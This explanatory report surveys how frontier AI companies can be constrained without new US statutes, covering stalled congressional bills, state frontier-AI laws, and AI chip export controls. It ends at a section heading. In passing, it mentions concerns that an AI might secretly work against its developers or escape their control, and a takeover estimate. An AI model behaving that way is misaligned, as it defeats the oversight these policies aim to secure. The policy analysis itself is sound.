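# Governing Frontier AI Without New Legislation

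## What ways are there to constrain AI companies without a new law?

AI governance consists of the rules, and the pressures that work like rules, under which companies build and sell AI systems. It includes legislation, which is what many people mean by the phrase, and also non-legislative measures, which constrain AI companies through existing law, contracts, courts or private parties rather than a new statute. For example, an agency can act under a law that is decades old, a government can refuse to buy a product, a court can order a company to change it, and an insurer can decline to cover it.

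The companies that matter most are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Laws need a more precise definition, and California's law covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control over AI systems. California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

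Before-the-fact controls, such as licences and pre-release tests, apply before harm occurs, while after-the-fact controls, such as damages and fines, apply afterwards. The distinction is somewhat blurry in practice, because a company that expects a large fine may take care in advance. That deterrent works only if the company can pay the fine and someone is still able to collect it, so the distinction matters more for catastrophic risk than for ordinary product defects.

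### The legal instruments

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as SB 53, the California act that requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency writes under authority from an earlier statute. For example, the Commerce Department used a 2018 export statute to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it can bind companies only where a statute already gives an agency authority over them. Joe Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to have the Commerce Department collect reports on the largest training runs.

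A contract term binds only those who sign the contract. In July 2025, for example, Donald Trump ordered agencies to include clauses on "ideological neutrality" in their contracts for language models. A court judgment decides a dispute between particular parties, as when a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics. Private companies can also set conditions for doing business without any public authority. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

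Some of these instruments are much easier to undo than others. Trump revoked Biden's executive order with a signature on the day he returned to office. An agency that withdraws an ordinary regulation has to publish its reasons, and opponents can sue over them. Only Congress can repeal a federal statute, and it is slow both to pass laws and to repeal them.

### Why Congress has been slow

To become law, a bill first has to get through a committee, which amends it and votes on it in a session called a markup. The chamber's leaders then have to give it time on the floor. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes, so the majority party nearly always needs votes from the other party. Both chambers must pass identical text, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its two-year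 term expires, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of bills in the two chambers to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Public indifference doesn't explain the delay, since 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI in a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Narrow bills about harms that people can already see have moved faster. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists one that the Senate passed in January 2026, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them.

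Congress has spent much of its effort on a separate question, whether to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* covers the next attempt, in which Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and gave up in December. Neither attempt included federal safety rules to replace the state ones, which probably made both easier to oppose.

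In March 2026, the White House again asked for federal preemption of state AI laws, this time proposing where state authority should end. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children but lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The exception matters because state attorneys general already use those general laws.

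### The main frontier AI bills

After March, preemption of state laws became a condition of a federal standard. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It paired duties for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the wording could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. The draft would also have given a basis in statute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also covered workforce policy, AI literacy and international standards.

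In July the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft and which Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, identifies as H.R. 9925. Large frontier developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, with information on whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would assess them. The think tank LawAI had called the June draft the best federal attempt to date but advised against passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other safety groups pressed the same point on the Senate in a letter of 16 September, asking for binding minimum standards that states would be free to exceed.

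Senate majority leader John Thune, commerce committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an unpublished AI bill. Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) relayed its terms from Reuters. Developers would have a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any markup would have to wait for the session after the November election.

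On the same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill at once unless a senator objects. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges" and an answer to the "patchwork" of state laws.

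Other members of Congress had their own proposals. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted an Energy Department testing programme. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Neither bill had the votes to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Kennedy had another kill switch bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on either proposal.

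On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had written and been circulating on Capitol Hill. It would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, passed California's thresholds (50 people or $1 billion), and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

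Anthropic's version differs from the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar text mainly in who has to go to court. Their text lets the government block a model and leaves the company to sue, while Anthropic's requires the government to sue first, and presumably the model stays on the market until the judge rules. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets standards for them.

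Hashim's most striking objection is that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today, because state legislatures and courts would lose the power to suspend one over catastrophic risk. If he is right, a new statute can remove non-legislative measures as well as add to them. He does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models escaping containment and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic said its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

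No frontier AI bill had become law by early December 2026. In November, lawmakers formed a bipartisan caucus on AI safety (Wheatley, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, 2026), and Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined another broad bill (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Democrats won the midterm elections and will control both chambers from January. A federal standard could follow, as Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, an essay with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick, but every pending bill has to start over in the new Congress, the 60-vote rule will still apply, and the president, who has called the issue a "hoax", will still be in office.

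### Who can act, and what they can threaten

Trump argued that he did not need legislation. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he posted in September, according to Roll Call. A good deal of power does exist, but it is spread among many people, plenty of whom do not answer to him.

| Who | Source of the power | What they can threaten | When it mostly applies |
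|---|---|---|---|
| President | Emergency and national-security statutes, command of the agencies | An order to agencies or, where a statute allows, to a company | Before harm |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office | Export statute of 2018 | Denial of a licence, a fine for selling without one | Before harm |
| Government buyer | Contract | Loss of a sale | Before harm |
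| Federal Trade Commission | Law against unfair or deceptive business practices | An order to change conduct, a fine for breaking it | After harm |
| European data protection authority | General Data Protection Regulation | A fine, an order to stop using data | Both |
| State attorney general | State consumer-protection law | A fine, a court order | After harm |
| Private plaintiff | Injury, contract and copyright law | Damages, a court order | After harm |
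| Standards body | Other people's use of its standards | Nothing directly | Before harm |
| Insurer | The policy | Loss of cover, a higher premium | Before harm |
| Compute provider, a company that rents out AI chips | Terms of service | Loss of computing power | Before harm |

Threatening to withhold something from an AI company is more effective when the company can't do without it. A developer with millions of paying customers can give up one government contract, but it needs chips to train a model. The providers that could cut off its access to chips may not want to, because the developer is often one of their largest customers.

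Standards bodies have no power to punish anyone. A technical standard starts to matter when a buyer writes it into a contract, a regulator accepts it as evidence of compliance, or a judge uses it to decide what a careful company would have done.

Courts can sometimes issue an injunction, an order that stops a company from doing something, before anyone gets hurt. But the plaintiff or attorney general who asks for one generally has to persuade the judge that the harm is likely, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that has never happened.

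Voluntary promises carry no penalty of their own. On the day that Cruz stopped Warner's bill, Trump and a group of technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. No company loses a licence or a sale by breaking it. A public promise can still gain legal force indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general can treat it as deception when a company advertises a safety practice that it does not follow.

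## Does doubt about AI governance mistake legislation for the whole of it?

People who doubt that governments can govern AI in time usually point to a record like that of Congress. Spelled out, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Governing frontier AI takes new statutes.
2. New statutes take years.
3. Very capable AI may arrive sooner.
4. So people who worry about AI should work on technical safety, meaning research on how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to catch them when they don't.

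### Who holds this view

The writers who come closest to making this argument each make only part of it. Soon after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace wrote a forum post on how governance plans should depend on the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They gave a 70 percent chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI came before 2030. They argued that governments are slow and that politicians would act only once voters cared, which would probably take more than seven years.

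The Quinnipiac poll suggests that most voters already want safety guardrails, but they may not vote on the issue. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, reports that about 1 percent of respondents name AI when Gallup asks an open question about the country's most important problem.

Campos and Ace doubted national policy, but they didn't conclude that everyone should do technical work. They recommended persuading AI companies directly and using the chip supply chain while a few suppliers still dominate it, for instance by getting those suppliers to build safety mechanisms into chips. Neither approach necessarily requires legislation, so their doubt didn't extend to governance as a whole.

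*What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) comes nearer to the technical conclusion. Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and he wanted a plan for a world in which AI could replace a top AI researcher by 2027. His priorities were to stop anyone stealing the models and to make sure the first AI to speed up safety research isn't secretly working against its developers. He assumed no major treaties and no "bigger legislation in the US and UK", though he allowed that governments might require some outside audits and some commitments that had been voluntary. He presented these as conservative planning assumptions, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that governance will fail.

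The Financial Times' *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* (2026) more clearly mistakes legislation for the whole of AI governance. The essay recalls how long governments took to act on carbon emissions, cigarettes and social media, notes that the United States has no federal law regulating AI, and concludes that a few AI labs will make the most consequential decisions. It leaves out export controls, court orders and contract terms, as well as California's law on frontier developers, which was already in force.

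Martin Wolf's doubts are harder to answer. In *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), a column republished in The Irish Times, he argues that governments should try to regulate AI but will probably fail. He cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who thinks Washington leaves the race among American companies alone largely because of the race between the United States and China. Pointing to existing legal powers doesn't answer this, because an agency using an old statute faces the same pressure not to slow American companies down.

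### The case for existing powers

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that governing AI does not always require a new statute. Federal agencies already regulate virtually every sector in which companies might deploy AI, and CSET's researchers called relying on those agencies the most effective strategy "at least in the near term". They used commercial aviation as a test case. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety standards for aircraft and their equipment, and it can apply them whether or not the equipment contains AI. The researchers found that the FAA needed to update how it tests software, trains staff and licenses pilots, but generally had the legal authority it needed.

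In the Council on Foreign Relations article *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, CSET analysts Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels argued that existing agencies could start at once, while a new regulator would have to wait for a divided Congress and then hire people who understood each industry. They thought it easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about aviation and every other industry.

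Courts don't have to wait for a new law either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program disabled thousands of computers in 1988. He was convicted under a computer-crime statute passed two years before the incident. According to the report, where formal rules are missing, oversight tends to fall to judges, who apply injury, criminal and contract law. Courts mostly act after the harm is done, though, and Morris was convicted more than a year after the damage.

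Other countries also rely on older institutions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 144 bodies that help govern general-purpose AI, of which only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Four in five existed before they took on AI duties.

### Where existing powers fall short

The same survey is also good evidence for the sceptics. It found only six provisions on evaluating AI in binding law across the twenty jurisdictions, and two of those set up evaluation institutions without requiring anyone to submit anything for evaluation. Most of these governments' AI legislation covered the use of AI in areas like public administration and finance.

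CSET's argument has a similar gap. The FAA can reject unsafe software in a cockpit, but it has no authority over how OpenAI trains a general-purpose model. No American agency oversees that training the way the FAA oversees aviation. A sector-by-sector approach therefore works best on ordinary uses of AI and worst on catastrophic risk, some of which arises before a model has any customers.

In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) asked whether the government could license AI hardware and the creation and release of frontier models without new legislation. Its short answer was "no", and it wrote that a robust regime "would almost certainly require new legislation". But it found several statutes that could support parts of such a regime, including the Defense Production Act and export control law. It also thought that a president generally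 shouldn't create a licensing programme for a major technology without Congress, even where an old statute might be read to allow it.

Congress wrote most of these statutes for other purposes, which gives companies an argument in court, as Corrigan and Daniels acknowledge. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency that claims power over AI under a 1950 law now has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one.

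Agencies can avoid that fight by asking companies to cooperate voluntarily, and the quickest measures often work this way. Executive Order 14409 set up government access to frontier models before their release, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) describes a similar limit in North Carolina, where the executive could create oversight teams and inventories of AI systems by itself, but only the legislature could create binding rights.

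These are strong objections to the idea that existing law can replace a licensing system. They don't show that existing law can do nothing to a frontier developer, and the sceptical argument depends on a claim close to that. Campos would probably say that the difference hardly matters. In the discussion under his post, he argued that only strong rules reduce the risk of extinction. His example was a requirement to keep the most advanced models cut off from outside networks during training.

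### Would a new law be out of date?

Scott Kupor, co-chair of the White House task force on superintelligence, has a different objection to legislation, one that would apply even if Congress could pass a bill in a week. He thinks rigid legislation would risk becoming obsolete immediately. He told Axios, for Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), that the worst course would be "to assume a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it.

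Legislation can fall behind AI development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that thresholds based on training compute, like California's, may become less useful because developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers. The EU had an even bigger problem with its AI Act. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so negotiators had to add them while the bill was going through.

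Legislators can plan for some of the ways a law goes out of date. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updated definitions every year, and the European Commission can change the EU's computing threshold without a new act. Agency rules also go out of date, so bypassing Congress doesn't necessarily avoid this. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how procedural requirements and court review have slowed American rulemaking so much that a rule can arrive after the problem has changed.

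Curi writes that Kupor and other officials think outside audits, with auditors reporting to company boards, could rival government oversight because securities law would give them force. This would be a non-legislative and quite flexible measure. But securities law protects investors. It might catch a company that misled its shareholders about a dangerous model, but it would do much less about one that disclosed the danger and released the model anyway.

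Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, takes the worry further. He told Robert Wiblin that "we just don't know enough yet" about the technology to govern it, and that early rules could lock society into a bad arrangement. The head of CeSIA replies that the disagreement is mainly about the probability of disaster. He believes the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, which would make a flawed law the smaller danger, but waiting would make more sense if the chance were very low.

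### How long new statutes take

The EU AI Act fits the sceptics' view that legislation is slow. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. Its duties on general-purpose models began to apply 51 months after the proposal, and the Commission could enforce them only after 63 months.

American states have been faster. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, about 12 months after its introduction. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it takes effect 22 months after its introduction, on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, less than six months after the governor signed it in July 2026.

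SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. RAISE imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for a report. SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state requires.

State legislatures have not been gridlocked as Congress has. In all three states one party held the governorship and both chambers, and ordinary bills don't need a supermajority like the Senate's 60 votes. But the 12-month figure for California leaves out SB 1047, a stronger bill that Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed. Counting from then, California took about 23 months and got a weaker law. New York's legislature passed a version of RAISE with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and Hochul's amendments cut the maximum to $1 million.

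Congress can also move quickly after a shock. Akash, a commenter on Hobbhahn's post, cited the Patriot Act, which became law about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The head of CeSIA doubts that AI will produce such a clear shock. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, officials he met still asked whether it was hype. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* suggests having draft regulation ready in case an incident does change minds.

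### Is technical work a better use of effort?

Even if statutes are too slow, effort shouldn't necessarily go to technical work instead, because a safety technique reduces risk only if companies use it. The CeSIA essay quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who now thinks about 40 known measures, none very hard, could remove much of the risk from misaligned AI, but has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will adopt. The essay also cites ratings from SaferAI, in which the best company scored 35 percent, while a company that copied every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59 percent.

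The essay's author says he runs an organisation that does advocacy. Holden Karnofsky has the opposite interest, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and his view is somewhere in between. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he recalls that animal welfare campaigners got much further by pressing companies to buy cage-free eggs than by seeking laws. He thinks AI companies might adopt cheap safety measures in the same way. But he sees no way to make the risk low unless government policy plays an important role, because only common rules can stop companies from racing each other.

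Timing matters less than the sceptical argument implies. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing both how likely very capable AI is to arrive at each date and how much good a plan would do if it arrived then. A measure that takes four years is useless if such AI arrives in two, but could matter a great deal if it arrives in six.

### Four tests for the alternatives

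Speed is the number of months from a public proposal to legal or commercial effect. The state laws set a baseline of roughly one to two years, so an enforcement case that takes four years to have an effect has no speed advantage over legislation.

How strongly a requirement binds a company depends on what the company loses by refusing to comply, and a statute can be weak by this measure too. RAISE applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

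A measure reaches frontier development if it changes how a company trains, tests, secures or releases its most capable models. A rule about chatbots for children may be fast, binding and worthwhile without doing any of this.

A constraint is durable if it survives a new president, a court challenge or a company's efforts to get round it. The comments on *Shift resources to advocacy now*, a LessWrong post, include both an argument for executive action when Congress looks unlikely to act and a complaint that pushing an order only one party supports is careless. Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months. State laws are harder for the federal government to undo, but Congress could still preempt them.

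## How do export controls on AI chips work, and whom do they constrain?

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. Since October 2022, an office of the US Commerce Department has used export controls to keep the most powerful AI chips away from Chinese companies. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them, so the controls can limit what Chinese companies build.

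### How a chip comes to need a licence

Congress gave the Commerce Department its main powers in the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. BIS, the department's export-control office, can keep a list of controlled items and forbid anyone to export them without a licence. The act also covers shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, as BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out. For a chip, the process runs like this:

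1. BIS puts the chip on the Commerce Control List under a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090.
2. The regulations tie each code to destinations. China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and advanced AI chips need a licence to go there.
3. The seller applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.
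4. BIS decides under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" it will nearly always refuse, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh each application on its merits.

A company that exports without a licence risks a fine of up to twice the value of the deal, and anyone who does it wilfully risks up to 20 years in prison.

Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States, but the foreign direct product rule brings them under American law. It covers items made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on American equipment, as every advanced chip factory does. BIS has extended this approach several times, for example to chipmaking tools in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024).

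Under the 2018 act, BIS can do all this without a new vote in Congress. Most agencies must publish a proposal, take comments and wait before a rule takes effect, but section 1762 of the act exempts export controls from those steps. BIS often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and accepts comments afterwards. Other agencies mostly reserve such rules for emergencies, according to a primer cited in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

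The same section shields export controls from the usual kind of lawsuit against an agency, in which a company argues that a rule is arbitrary or poorly reasoned. This makes the controls harder for Nvidia to fight but also easier for a president to drop, since nobody can use that kind of suit to make BIS justify a reversal.

### Total processing performance

BIS decides which chips to control largely by their total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do. The formula is:

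TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation, the step neural networks repeat most, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of these operations per second. Manufacturers usually count each one as two operations, so in practice anyone can calculate total processing performance, the measure the export controls use, by multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length, which is the size in bits of the numbers involved.

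Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, which gives the same TPP. The formula includes bit length so that a chip doesn't score higher just by working with smaller numbers.

### Four years of changing rules

BIS issued its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule controlled chips that scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of this measure and could also exchange data with other chips very quickly. It narrowly covered Nvidia's A100, which scored about 5,000. Nvidia then made versions with slower connections between chips, called the A800 and H800, and sold them to China legally for about a year.

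In October, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the rule's test of connection speed with tests of total processing performance (TPP) and TPP per square millimetre of chip, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 is just under a limit of 2,400.

The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system that mostly exempted close allies, shut out China and capped how many chips most other countries could import. Industry and several allied governments protested. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

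BIS then took 18 months to formally repeal the Diffusion Rule, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to clarify that a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company still needed a licence. That requirement dated from November 2023 and had never depended on that rule, as the law-firm note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains.

The H20 had a similar history. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock and commitments. In July the administration promised the licences, and in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Critics pointed out that the 2018 act forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

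BIS reversed itself again that autumn. At the end of September it extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses at least half-owned by those companies. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed a trade truce, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November, about six weeks after it appeared.

The H200 was a bigger concession. It has the same TPP as the H100, with more and faster memory. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated that both chips exceed the TPP limit almost tenfold. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, it warned that selling the H200 would depart substantially from the administration's own strategy. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales and that the government would take 25 percent.

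In its formal rule of 15 January 2026, BIS moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as long as their memory wasn't too fast. The limit is just above the TPP of AMD's MI325X, which is about 20,900.

Sellers have to meet many conditions. Their shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half their shipments of that chip to American customers, and the exports can't delay any American order. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample of each shipment to check that the chips are no faster than the seller declared. Nobody has to test the models that a Chinese company trains on the chips.

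### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could still rent one abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let a company in Beijing train models on them, even though Nvidia couldn't ship the same chips to Beijing.

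BIS closed much of this gap with an interim final rule filed on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule applies worldwide and continues to apply after the chips are sold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre can need a licence years after buying its chips if it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold.

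Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips that reach it.

| Chip | TPP of one chip (approximate) | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 5,070 |
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 570 |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 210 |

A threshold of 760 H100s is low for training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, with a combined total processing performance of about 32 million. At 40 percent of their peak speed, a fairly typical rate, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law begins to apply.

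BIS adds together data centres that share work and data over a network. A company that rented 700 chips in each of several data centres to stay under the threshold would probably have to link them this way to train one large model.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. The data-centre rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

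Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January. Morrison Foerster's lawyers warn that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier rentals were legal, so operators could face penalties for deals they thought were allowed.

BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's report, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The White House seems to have taken closer control of a policy that a specialist office used to run, so future changes could depend even more on the president's dealings with China.

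### The short-lived control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule contained one control on AI models themselves, which applied to their weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put the weights of certain advanced models on the control list under the code 4E091. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless anyone could download their weights.

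A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to much of the world, though American companies could still have stored them in closely allied countries. So the rule would have constrained frontier developers in the United States only in where they kept their models and how well they secured them abroad. A company that trained a dangerous model in Texas and kept the weights there would have had no obligations to BIS under the rule. Selling access to the model over the internet wouldn't have counted as exporting the weights.

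No developer ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091, the government's only export control specifically on frontier models, because BIS stopped enforcement before the compliance date. The November 2026 rule deleted 4E091 but kept the foreign direct product rule for chips and tightened control of the hardware.

### What the controls did to Chinese developers

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had counted, and China about 15 percent, though its count covered only a fraction of the world's clusters. American companies would probably have led even without the controls, because they spend more. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was chip restrictions, not money.

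The controls also limit the quality of the chips that can be exported. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that the performance gap was 23.6 times under the old rules and could shrink to 3.54 times under proposed changes. These ratios match a B300's performance relative to an H20 and an H200, respectively. If those are the chips being compared, the decision to allow H200 exports gave up most of the per-chip advantage that the controls had created.

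America's large lead in chips has produced only a modest lead in models. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Chinese companies stayed this close through more efficient training, chips rented abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

By late 2026, renting computing power overseas and distillation had both become harder. Moonshot, a Beijing developer, usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag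 behind competitors at up to nine months.

The Moonshot figure comes from unnamed people and applies to a complete cutoff, which the November rule may not achieve. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source attributed the delay partly to better defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. The chip rule had barely begun, so it can't have caused that delay, but the source said the rule could push the release into 2027.

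Z.AI did release a smaller model that month. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets the model perform as well as others about three or four times its size. If this is accurate, a shortage of computing power may hold back Chinese developers less than one would expect from their chip counts.

Within about a week of the rule taking effect, some data centres in Asia were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, The Business Times reported. The hourly price of renting a B300 fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19. This drop is consistent with a large group of customers having to leave the market, though rental prices move for many reasons.

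### Smuggling and enforcement

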